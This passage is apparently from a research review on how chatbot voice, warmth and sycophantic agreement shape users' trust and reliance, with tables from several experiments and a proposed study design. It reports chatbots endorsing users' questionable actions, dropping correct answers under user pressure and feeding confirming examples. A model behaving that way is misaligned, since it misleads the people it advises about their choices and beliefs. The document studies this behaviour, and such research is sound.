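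Listening may also affect how people weigh risks. The University of Chicago's *All research* describes three experiments in which people judged the benefits of a new technology to outweigh its risks by a wider margin when they heard about it than when they read about it. Hearing a chatbot describe a loan might likewise make the loan seem more worth the risk, although the experiments did not involve decisions about money.

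Cohn and colleagues' result is the main reason to doubt that every effect of voice comes from spoken words vanishing once they are said. Their listeners had the full text on the screen and still rated the answers as more accurate. Some may have stopped reading once the voice began, but they could have reread any sentence they doubted. More than one process is probably at work. Vanishing words seem to explain much of why people follow spoken recommendations, while something about the voice itself seems to raise the perceived accuracy of an answer. *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022) proposes that a human-like impression and the mental effort of listening could each stop people from noticing that an assistant is trying to persuade them.

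### Crossing voice with sycophancy

None of these experiments varied both the chatbot's voice and whether it agreed with the user, and such an experiment may not exist yet. Some come close. In *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams*, Westby, Radke and colleagues (2024) varied how human an assistant's voice sounded and how helpful its contribution to a team was. Whether a human-like voice made the assistant seem more or less human and alive depended on how helpful it was. Hilken and co-authors varied voice (enthusiastic or calm) and warmth (a sociable or businesslike manner), but not agreement.

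The best template for measuring overreliance is an experiment that used only text. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer difficult two-choice questions and then discuss some of them with an AI that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When people never learned the correct answers, an AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-wrong AI persuaded them 21% of the time and the always-right one 67%. Repeating the experiment with a lifelike voice, a flat voice and text would show directly whether a voice makes people follow wrong advice more often.

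Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the persuasion, but the association makes a combined test of voice and sycophancy seem worthwhile.

Such a test would need a different measure. Counting how many people switch answers can show the effect of an AI that argues against them, but people who believe a sycophantic chatbot that agrees with them keep the answer they already had. The driver was already planning to make the loan, so agreement might only lead them to lend more or to skip a call to the bank.

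Researchers could test whether a lifelike voice makes sycophancy more harmful by asking people to bet on their answers. Each participant would choose an answer, stake up to $10 on it and tell the chatbot their choice. One version of the chatbot would agree with whatever they said, while another would give the correct answer in equally friendly words. Some participants would hear the reply in a lifelike voice and others in a flat one. A third group would read it as text that vanished word by word, to separate the effect of the voice from the effect of being unable to reread. Everyone could then change their answer, change their bet or pay a few cents to look the answer up. If people who started out wrong raised their bets or skipped the check more often after hearing agreement in a lifelike voice than in a flat one, the voice would have made sycophancy more harmful.

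The experiment would have to be large. It would test whether agreement reduces checking more in a lifelike voice than in a flat one, which requires four groups (lifelike or flat voice, agreeing or correcting). Suppose each group has *n* people who start out wrong, and about half of them pay to check. The difference between the two reductions then has a standard error of about 1/√*n*, and it must be about 2.8 standard errors for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To detect a 10-percentage-point difference, they would need about 784 people in each group, or just over 3,100 altogether. If half of all participants answered correctly at the outset, they would have to recruit more than 6,200. Detecting an effect of the same size from the voice alone would take only a quarter as many.

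## Experiments that vary how friendly a chatbot sounds

Researchers can change how friendly a typed chatbot is just by rewriting its instructions, whereas an experiment on voice and agreement would need thousands of people and several synthetic voices. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) varied a chatbot's friendliness this way and also varied whether it agreed with the user. Their results bear on a common fear that friendliness and agreement reinforce each other, so that people are most easily deceived by a chatbot that combines them.

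### Friendly agreement can seem fake

Sun and Wang had 224 American adults chat for about six minutes with GPT-4o about self-driving cars, a topic that had split opinion almost evenly in a pretest. Every version of the chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the person's view. The agreeing versions then argued only for that view, while the balanced versions kept giving both sides. Sun and Wang instructed the friendly versions to be warm and encouraging, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and the neutral ones to be professional and avoid emotion or praise.

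Participants then rated how artificial, insincere or eager to please the chatbot had seemed. Sun and Wang turned the answers into an authenticity score from 1 to 7.

| | Gave both sides | Agreed with the user |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| **Friendly** | 4.03 | 3.55 |

Agreeing with users made the friendly chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. The difference between these two effects is statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the evidence for each effect on its own is weak. Sun and Wang call the friendly chatbot's 0.48-point drop significant, but based on the standard errors they report, it falls slightly short of the usual threshold.

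They measured trust in three ways: whether people found the chatbot reliable and expert, whether they felt some emotional bond with it, and whether they intended to keep using it. They estimate how much agreement affected trust through authenticity, but don't report the average trust in each of the four versions. All three kinds of trust followed the same pattern. For reliability and expertise, the estimates imply that agreement lowered ratings of the friendly chatbot by about 0.09 points on a seven-point scale and raised ratings of the neutral one by about 0.07.

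Other effects increased trust. People felt less irritated and defensive when the chatbot agreed with them, which raised the same trust ratings by about 0.25 points. Friendly wording made people feel more as if they were in contact with someone, which raised the ratings by 0.16 points. These estimates come from separate statistical models, so they can't simply be added, but people may well have trusted the friendly, agreeing chatbot as much as the others overall. The finding that friendly agreement lowers trust therefore holds only for the part of trust that depends on seeming sincere.

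In their comments, 26 of the people who talked to the friendly, agreeing chatbot were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man" whom people tend not to take seriously. A man who got the neutral, agreeing version thought it agreed with him because "I was making good points", when it had been programmed to agree.

This is some evidence that charm doesn't always make flattery more effective. People may take lavish praise as a sign that the agreement is worthless. The result also suggests that the cool reply in the food-truck table ("Correct. The note secures the money. Go ahead.") could be harder to recognise as flattery than the gushing one. Of the people who started out for or against self-driving cars, 73% kept or strengthened their view after talking to the neutral, agreeing chatbot, compared with 68% for the friendly, agreeing one and about 59% for the two balanced ones. With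 roughly 50 people in each group, though, the gap between 73% and 68% amounts to two or three people, and opinions did not shift significantly overall.

The friendly, balanced chatbot scored close to the highest for authenticity. Several people liked that it acknowledged their view and then gave them something new to think about. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a chatbot to correct people warmly.

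The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of warmth. First, the scripts differed in more than warmth. The friendly script included "You're absolutely right!", so even the balanced version expressed some agreement, and it often praised users' remarks more than they deserved. The neutral script was also more formal. Second, participants barely noticed the difference in manner, rating the friendly versions 4.97 for qualities such as warmth and politeness and the neutral ones 4.81.

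Sun and Wang's participants also had no other task, so they may have been quicker to suspect flattery than the distracted people in Lee's 2010 experiment.

### An assistant that argues with the experts

Sun and Wang asked people only for opinions. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had 407 people in the United Kingdom make a decision, talk to a chatbot and then decide again.

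Participants read about Harborview, an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts had listed the project's risks and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant running on GPT-5.4, which had instructions to present the experts' estimates as exaggerated and to use the same prepared arguments with everyone.

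The assistant came in four versions, with or without a warm style and with or without tailored answers. Half of the participants got a warm version, which praised their questions ("Great question") and used emojis. Half got a tailored version, which used a sentence such as "Let me explain it based on your background in..." followed by analogies from their job, studies or hobbies.

| Assistant | Fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Approvers who switched to rejection |
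|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 | 56% |

The assistant that was neither warm nor tailored to the user was the most persuasive. Adding only warmth or only tailoring cut its effect on people's confidence by more than half. The version with both had most of the plain version's effect, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Warmth made no significant difference on average across tailored and untailored answers.

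Yazan and colleagues suggest that the plain assistant may have seemed cold but competent, which suits a question about flood risk, and that emojis may have made the warm one seem less capable. They did not test either explanation. The separate effects of warmth and tailoring were only just significant (p = 0.031 and 0.033) and smaller than the study could reliably detect. Studies that find such small effects tend to overestimate them. After the researchers adjusted for readability, neither effect was significant, though the interaction between warmth and tailoring remained.

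Decisions changed much more than ratings. Average confidence in the experts fell by only 7 points, from 67 to 60, but 57% of the people who had first approved the budget now rejected it. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. The experiment had no comparison group that reconsidered without the assistant, so some of the switching may have happened anyway. The large difference between the two switching rates suggests that the assistant caused most of it.

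Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed how many people switched or how much trust they reported. The budget had no correct answer, so the experiment measures reliance but cannot show overreliance.

### How much a null result can hide

The last column of the table shows that, of the people who first approved the budget, 80 out of 140 (57%) switched after talking to a neutral assistant and 86 out of 151 (57%) switched after talking to a warm one. These raw rates suggest that warmth has no effect on decisions, but they aren't enough to establish it.

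But chance could have hidden a real difference. If the experiment were repeated, the gap between the two groups would typically vary by about 6 percentage points between runs. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of warmth runs from a decrease of about 12 points in the share of people switching to an increase of about 11 points. An experiment of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point difference but would probably miss a 5-point one.

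If a friendlier manner led 5 more people in every hundred to go against the experts, the effect would matter, because a popular chatbot talks to hundreds of millions of people. Detecting an effect of that size reliably would take roughly 4,300 participants.

A larger experiment produced a more informative null result. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. Some got a warm, empathetic chatbot that asked friendly follow-up questions, and others got a factual one. The researchers also varied how humanlike the chatbot's design was, using features such as a name, informal language and changes in response speed.

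Combining warm wording with a human-like design made the chatbot seem more human, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and people wrote more messages to it. But they did not trust it more in a game with real incentives, in which they chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI. The average amounts were almost identical, and a further test ruled out any difference larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, which is much stronger evidence than failing to find an effect.

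Even this result is limited, because it is an average over countries that may differ. In Brazil, the more human-like chatbots raised people's stated trust, while in Japan, the human-like design without the warmth lowered it. These differences are tentative, since each country had only about 100 people per version. Trusting an AI with points is also different from believing what it says about a loan.

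### Warmth makes a chatbot seem human, competence makes it trusted

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared how friendliness and competence affect trust in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. Their 115 participants, mostly young adults in Los Angeles, had more than 2,000 exchanges with a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0. Each person discussed one topic: biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships.

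The researchers had 58 of the participants rate nine versions of a chatbot on seven-point scales. The versions covered every combination of minimal, medium and maximal warmth and competence. Because the same people judged all nine, the comparison is more sensitive than would be expected from such a small sample.

| Change in the chatbot | Seemed more human by | Stated trust rose by |
|---|---|---|
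| Warmth, minimal to medium | 1.02 | 0.54 |
| Warmth, minimal to maximal | 1.31 | 0.60 |
| Competence, minimal to medium | no significant change | 1.97 |
| Competence, minimal to maximal | no significant change | 2.31 |

Competence raised trust about four times as much as warmth did, but only warmth made the chatbot seem more human. So a chatbot can seem noticeably more human without being trusted much more, as in the study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues. Warmth also slightly raised how competent people thought the chatbot was, by about 0.4 points, which may partly explain why it raised trust at all.

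Almost all of the benefit of warmth came from raising it above the lowest setting. Going from medium to maximal warmth made no significant difference to trust or to how human the chatbot seemed. This may explain why other experiments find little effect. Participants in *Personalized to Persuade* rated even the neutral assistant's warmth at 4.5 out of 7, so the experiment compared a fairly friendly chatbot with a friendlier one. Making an already friendly chatbot effusive probably adds little trust.

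The other 57 participants used chatbots with different degrees of empathy. They trusted a chatbot about half a point more when it tried to understand the user's point of view. When it seemed to share the user's feelings, they found it more human but did not trust it significantly more. The driver with the food truck may therefore trust a chatbot more if it says "you want to help your cousin without risking your savings" than if it says "I'm so excited for you both!"

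People trust competence more than warmth, but they can only judge the competence they see. Kadambi and colleagues made some chatbots obviously incompetent, whereas a fluent chatbot that is wrong about promissory notes may look as competent as one that is right. The researchers also measured trust with a single question and did not test whether anyone acted on the chatbots' answers. They suggest that high warmth without competence made the chatbot seem less human, perhaps because it came across as sycophantic, but they found no significant interaction between warmth and competence to support this.

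### What people say and what they do

People can rely on a chatbot they say they don't trust, or disregard advice from one they say they do, because reliance also depends on the particular advice, what else they know and how much trouble it would be to check.

*Personalized to Persuade* found that people who said they knew more about AI had less faith in the assistant's honesty and impartiality, but were more likely to reject the budget after hearing the assistant's arguments. Judging only by their answers about trust, a researcher would have thought them the more cautious group. They may have been overconfident in their ability to judge the advice, or they may have found the arguments good despite doubting the source.

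People who thought the assistant was honest and unbiased were more likely to side with it, but feeling comfortable relying on it did not predict their decisions. Participants answered these questions after deciding, so some may have rated the assistant highly because they had just sided with it.

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) describes a laboratory study with 64 participants. They were more satisfied with AI advisers that had an extroverted personality, and felt more emotional trust in them, even though those advisers gave worse advice.

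*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) comes closest to measuring overreliance, because its questions have right and wrong answers. The experiment gave 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot suggested an answer to each, and three of the six were wrong. The warm version gave the same answers as the neutral one, but opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and emotional words. Participants could look things up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

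When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often (p = 0.030). Warm wording roughly doubled the estimated odds of agreeing, which would raise a person's chance of accepting a wrong answer from 40% to about 58%. This is the best evidence in these experiments that warm wording can cause overreliance.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Warmth's estimated effect on agreement was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though not quite significant (p = 0.057), so warmth may have increased agreement in general and not specifically with errors. Across all six questions, warmth had no significant effect on agreement or accuracy. Even on the questions the chatbot got wrong, people using the warm version did not give significantly fewer correct answers. Each question had four options, so some people who accepted the chatbot's wrong answer might otherwise have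 picked a different wrong one.

Warmth had no detectable effect on checking either. People's habits mattered far more, with 82 people visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven people mentioned its warmth, four of them as a drawback. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth works without people noticing. That is possible, but people who weren't influenced by warmth would also have had no reason to mention it.

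| Experiment | People and task | Effect on stated trust | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Wang | 224 Americans, opinions on self-driving cars | Mixed, depending on agreement | Not measured |
| Kadambi and colleagues | 58 mostly young adults, four topics | Small rise | Not measured |
| *Personalized to Persuade* | 407 people in the UK, invented budget | None detected | None detected on decisions |
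| *The Decision to Verify* | 199 people, factual questions | Not tested | More agreement with wrong answers, no detected change in checking or accuracy |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | 2,400 people in six countries, everyday chat | None overall | None in a trust game, but more messages |

The rise in stated trust that Kadambi and colleagues found does not contradict the null results, because their lowest setting was colder than an ordinary chatbot. Unlike the driver, participants in these experiments could not lose their savings and did not come to the chatbot hoping for a particular answer.

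Training a model to be warm can also make its answers less accurate. None of the five experiments captured this effect, because the researchers either controlled what the chatbot argued or measured only how people reacted to it. If a user follows half of a chatbot's answers whether or not it is warm, a drop in accuracy of 7.4 percentage points, as in the *Nature* study, would still lead to nearly 4 fewer correct decisions in every hundred.

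### Warm words and warm voices

We can learn little about a warm voice from these experiments, because their chatbots' friendliness came from praise, exclamation marks and emojis. A gentle voice can deliver plain words. If a chatbot kindly tells the driver "You can lose it", there is no compliment to distrust. If people become suspicious because they recognise flattering phrases, they might not notice a warm tone. The tone might equally have no effect, since listeners in the product-review experiment found a cheerful voice no more attractive than a neutral one.

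Typed chats also lack much of what makes a conversation feel human. In an earlier part of their research, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked 1,100 people in ten countries what had made a chatbot seem human or not. About a third mentioned the flow of the conversation and 23% the speed of its replies, while fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth. Full-duplex voice models directly change both flow and speed. The researchers caution that voice might produce stronger reactions than text.

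The findings about what a chatbot says should carry over to spoken chatbots better than those about its manner. An argument against an expert's estimate is the same whether people read it or hear it, and listeners can also recognise a chatbot that agrees with everything they say.

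## Experiments that vary how much a chatbot agrees

It matters that users can recognise a chatbot that agrees with everything, because its agreement is no evidence that a claim is true. Suppose the driver with the food-truck loan is 60% sure that their cousin will pay the money back, and asks an adviser who endorses 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones. In 100 such cases, the adviser says yes in 48 of the 60 where the cousin repays and in 12 of the 40 where the cousin doesn't. A yes is therefore right 48 times out of 60, so it should make the driver 80% sure. A second yes from an equally good and independent adviser should raise that to about 91%.

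A second adviser says yes 95% of the time, whatever the truth. This adviser endorses 57 of the 60 good loans and 38 of the 40 bad ones, so a yes leaves the driver 60% sure that a loan is good, however often they hear it. The harm comes from mistaking this adviser for the first, because the driver then becomes 80% sure after one yes and 91% sure after two, without any evidence. A driver who had decided to lend only when at least 75% sure would lend after the first yes.

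Even partial suspicion limits the damage. A driver who thinks the adviser is equally likely to be either kind should become about 68% confident after one yes and 70% after two. From the third yes onwards, their confidence should slowly fall back towards 60%, because unbroken agreement makes the adviser look increasingly like a yes-man. So the harm depends on how often real chatbots say yes when they shouldn't, and on whether users allow for it.

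### True examples that mislead

A chatbot can create false confidence without saying anything untrue. If the driver asks whether family loans get repaid, the chatbot could describe five that were. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) work out what happens to a perfectly logical user who receives examples chosen to fit their own guess.

Let *P*(*h*) be how likely the user thinks hypothesis *h* is, and *P*(*d*|*h*) how likely example *d* would be if *h* were true. A user who takes the example for a fair one updates their belief in *h* to

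*P*(*d*|*h*)*P*(*h*) / *S*(*d*),

where *S*(*d*) is the sum of *P*(*d*|*k*)*P*(*k*) over every hypothesis *k* they are considering. Now imagine many such users. Each tells the chatbot one hypothesis, choosing it in proportion to their beliefs, and the chatbot invents an example to match. The share of users who see example *d* is then also *S*(*d*). Multiplying the updated belief by that share cancels *S*(*d*), and adding up over all possible examples leaves *P*(*h*). On average, the users believe exactly what they believed before.

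Each individual's belief does change, however. Suppose everyone in a crowd gives one rule a 60% chance of being right and another 40%. About 60% of them will name the first rule, and the rest will name the second. If they stick to their rule through enough matching examples, they will become certain of it, but the crowd as a whole will be no nearer the truth. With fair examples, everyone would have ended up at the right rule, provided it was one of those they were considering. The users' only mistake is about where the examples come from, so the result doesn't depend on vanity or wishful thinking.

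Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants learned that 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and had three rounds with a chatbot, GPT-5.1, to work it out. In each round they saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people can easily guess something narrower, such as "numbers going up by two". Anyone who then sees 8-10-12 will feel they were right, whereas seeing 2-8-14, which also fits the rule, would show them that their guess was wrong.

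| How the chatbot chose new sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list that fitted the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effect as the one told to confirm users' guesses. Users who saw random sequences instead found the rule five times as often. Their confidence fell sharply, which was appropriate because most had started with a wrong guess.

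The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. Confirming and contradicting sequences differed by 30 points in their effect on confidence, but the difference in how many people found the rule could be due to chance. The uninstructed chatbot did significantly worse than the contradicting one only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). Dropout also differed between groups, with 16% of the random group never giving a final rating, against 2% of the confirming group. This may have raised the random group's score.

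A fifth version of the chatbot was instructed to validate people's thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but was not told which sequences to show. Of its users, 11.8% (only about six people) found the rule, twice the share for the uninstructed chatbot. The examples people saw mattered more than praise, which evidently wasn't needed to keep them from finding the rule.

The uninstructed model may not have been sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have treated a user's guess as a request for supporting examples, or continued the conversation in a consistent way. The result for the user is the same in either case. The puzzle was also abstract and took about five minutes, so people had little reason to doubt the chatbot or to care if they were wrong.

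United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes another mathematical model, in which the user makes a bolder claim each time the chatbot agrees, and the chatbot endorses that claim too. Even an ideally rational user can spiral into a false belief this way.

### How often chatbots side with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports the best-known measurements of how readily chatbots agree with users. The team gave 11 models three sets of prompts and counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

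| Prompts | Number | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts whose author readers had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about potentially harmful actions | 6,560 | No comparison | 47% |

The third set included someone considering pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and someone planning to lie about having sent paperwork on time.

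The article's headline finding is that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". The 49 is in percentage points and is roughly the average of the gaps in the first two rows of the table. On the advice questions, the models were between 38 and 55 percentage points above the human figure of 39%, as The Decoder notes, so the typical model endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. Many readers have misread the 49 as a relative increase, which would mean a rise from 39% to only 58%. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, for example, says that a chatbot is 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm a user's view.

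The posts in the second row come from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether they behaved badly. The human score is zero because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts with a guilty verdict. Another group of people would have excused some of the posters. According to the study's October 2025 preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the models had to answer these posts with only a verdict, so the 51% doesn't describe replies that a user would normally read.

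For the other two sets, the researchers left out replies that took no explicit side. In the advice set, this left only 885 of 3,027 replies for the typical model, so the 87% is the share of endorsements among the minority of replies that took a side. According to the preprint, when the team counted the ambiguous replies in other ways, models still endorsed users far more often than people did. The team ran the tests between March and August 2025, with GPT-5 as the newest model, so the figures may not hold for chatbots in late 2026.

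### Less willing to apologise

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments, with 2,405 Americans in total, to test how a chatbot's agreement affects people in a conflict. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum, such as a conflict over household responsibilities. In all four, readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants saw either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a rewritten one that took the readers' side. In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns.

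Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour.

| Experiment | People | Effect of agreement on feeling in the right | Effect of agreement on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
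| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, probably because they knew more about the dispute than the chatbot did and had already formed a view. They were still considerable for one short chat. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants whose chatbot had disagreed with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot had agreed.

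One possible reason is that the agreeing chatbot kept attention on the user. According to the preprint, it raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies in the live chats, while the disagreeing chatbot did so much more often. This analysis was exploratory, and the experiment didn't vary perspective-taking separately from agreement.

The main weakness is that participants received either approval or disapproval, with no neutral reply for comparison. The researchers left out neutral replies because they had found that people often took them as mild approval. The results therefore can't show how much of each difference came from agreement making people more self-righteous and how much from criticism making them more contrite.

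In the live chat, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both verdicts were fixed before the user told their story, so neither was evidence of whether the user had acted well. The experiment shows that people shift towards a verdict that has nothing to do with the facts of their case, which is worrying, but it doesn't show that the disagreeing chatbot brought them closer to the truth. In the imagined disputes, the critical reply at least matched what most outsiders thought.

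Rathje and colleagues included a neutral comparison in their political experiments. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate peoples perceptions that they are better than average* describes how participants discussed issues such as gun control with an agreeing, a disagreeing or an uninstructed chatbot, while a control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. Participants rated their views before and after. Batista and Griffiths report that brief conversations with agreeing chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. These results make it less likely that the effects Cheng and colleagues found come entirely from people feeling hurt by criticism.

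### The same verdict from a friend or a machine

In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied how friendly the reply was. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in the tone of a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you", while keeping its content. Half of the participants read a friendly version, and the other half read a neutral, machine-like one.

Friendliness had no significant effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends, and it didn't change the effect of agreement. The researchers estimated the two-point effect of agreement to within about a third of a point either way, so they could have missed a small effect of friendliness, but hardly one close to two points. This is the clearest evidence so far that what a chatbot endorses influences people's judgement of their own conduct much more than how warmly it does so. However,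 the replies were written, and a friendly spoken voice might have a different effect.

Style did affect what people thought of the chatbot. Agreement raised moral trust, meaning belief in the chatbot's honesty and integrity, but significantly less when the reply was friendly. Moral trust rose by an estimated 0.6 points or so with neutral replies and hardly at all with friendly ones, although the estimates are uncertain enough that the true difference between the two styles could be close to zero. This resembles Sun and Wang's finding that friendly agreement can seem insincere. In this experiment, though, friendly agreement influenced people's judgements as much as neutral agreement did.

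In the second experiment, everyone read advice written by an AI, but half were told that a person had written it. People rated the "human" advice as better and more trustworthy, yet it influenced them no more than the same advice attributed to an AI. Again, higher stated trust did not mean greater influence. Labelling a chatbot as an AI would therefore probably not protect users from its flattery.

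Agreement had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective, as the worked example would predict. Someone who believes an adviser judges each case on its merits should take its agreement seriously. In the preprint's experiments, participants used words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often for the agreeing chatbot as for the disagreeing one, so many of them seem to have mistaken a chatbot that was set up to agree for one that judges each case on its merits. But the researchers didn't assign these impressions at random, and people may call advice objective because it has already convinced them.

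People may notice a chatbot's flattery and still be influenced by it. Dan Jurafsky, a co-author of the study, said users know that models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic" (Fortune, 2026).

### People like being agreed with

Participants in the *Science* study rated agreeing replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the style experiment and the live chat, they also reported 6–9% more trust in the agreeing chatbot and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. These differences are modest, given that the other chatbot in the live chat was instructed to condemn participants.

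Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used a gentler alternative. They gave GPT-5.4-mini one of three sets of instructions, or none. The "objective" instructions were to remain respectful, judge claims on their merits, and change position only if the user offered a good reason. The mildly sycophantic instructions were to support the user and raise concerns only gently, and the strongly sycophantic ones were to put agreement ahead of accuracy.

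| Version | Correct on general knowledge | Correct after a user pushed for a wrong answer | Cleared both sides of the same dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% | 19% |
| No instructions | 54% | 60% | 25% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 45% | 41% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 9% | 63% |

All four versions were about equally accurate before their answers were challenged, but they differed in how many correct answers they kept afterwards. The model given no instructions abandoned far more of them than necessary.

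In the first of two experiments, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. They rated the objective version lowest. On five-point scales, it scored 0.78 points below the uninstructed model for respect, 0.64 below for satisfaction and 0.52 below for trust. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the uninstructed one. A developer would therefore have gained no approval from these users by adding flattery, and might have lost some by removing what was already there.

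Naveed and Fain call this an accuracy-approval gap. People were discussing matters of opinion, so they couldn't see the objective version's main advantage, and the gap doesn't mean that they preferred wrong answers. When Jones and colleagues told people the correct answers after each conversation, an AI that was always wrong became much less persuasive. People seldom get such feedback in quarrels and political arguments, which may be why they still find agreement attractive there.

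The instructions also changed tone and agreement together. The objective version disagreed more and was probably less soothing, and Naveed and Fain say they can't tell which of these people disliked. The low score for respect suggests that tone played a part, since the model had been told to be respectful. A developer could solve the problem by making the chatbot disagree more kindly if tone was the only cause, but that wouldn't fully solve it if people dislike disagreement itself.

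The differences in approval had few detectable effects. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, whichever version they talked to. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, 9.7% with the strongly sycophantic version and 3.6% with the uninstructed one. The gap between the objective and uninstructed versions could be a benefit of honest disagreement, but part of it may be luck, since there is no obvious reason for strong sycophancy to lower people's confidence.

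In the second experiment, 198 other people wrote two emails of complaint and revised them with the chatbot's feedback. Those using the objective version added about 15 words per email, compared with 7 for those using the mildly sycophantic one. An AI grader rated the final emails equally good. However, the task was easy, because even a flattering chatbot can point out a missing order number. The harm from sycophancy would be easier to see in work with a serious flaw that the writer hadn't noticed.

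### Intentions, and a single sitting

Most of these results are answers to questionnaires, and people who tell a researcher whether they will apologise may later do the opposite. The letters in the *Science* study are closer to behaviour, but nobody sent them. Researchers could ask participants a week later whether they had contacted the other person and, if possible, ask the other person too.

Each experiment also lasted one sitting, so the effects may fade. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) offers some evidence that such effects can persist. Fifty-three people rated moral scenarios and then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements. Their views moved in the intended direction, whether stricter or more lenient, and had moved further two weeks later. Conversations with a control chatbot did not change their views.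 However, the sample was small, and the study tested deliberate persuasion, whereas a sycophantic chatbot supports what people already think. Trials lasting weeks give better evidence of what repeated agreement does.

### Who decides whether the user is right?

Personal disputes have no definitive right answer, so it is hard to say how much agreement is too much. In *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Simanaitis (2026) describes a letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected that popular online comments may not reflect how people deal with each other in real life, where they also flatter.

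Cheng and colleagues concede part of this in their published reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. The right human comparison depends on whether people want an adviser, an editor or a neutral outsider, and users often expect one chatbot to be all of these. They compared models with people who had no stake in the dispute because many users see AI as neutral. They also got similar results using paid online workers' judgements instead of Reddit's, which answers the complaint that Reddit is unusually harsh. These results don't show how chatbots compare with friends and relatives, who may flatter more but also have to live with the consequences.

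The last column of Naveed and Fain's table avoids much of the problem because it doesn't require a human verdict. All four versions of the model were given the same 1,591 disputes twice, once from each side. A model that tells both parties they did nothing wrong may occasionally be right, since some quarrels are nobody's fault. But if the objective version is right to clear both sides in 19% of the disputes, the strongly sycophantic one is wrong to do so in at least 43%. By the same standard, the uninstructed model wrongly clears both sides in about 5%, far below the 51% from the Reddit test. The two tests used different models and disputes, so they don't contradict each other, but they show how much an estimate of sycophancy depends on the method.

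### When validation is the right answer

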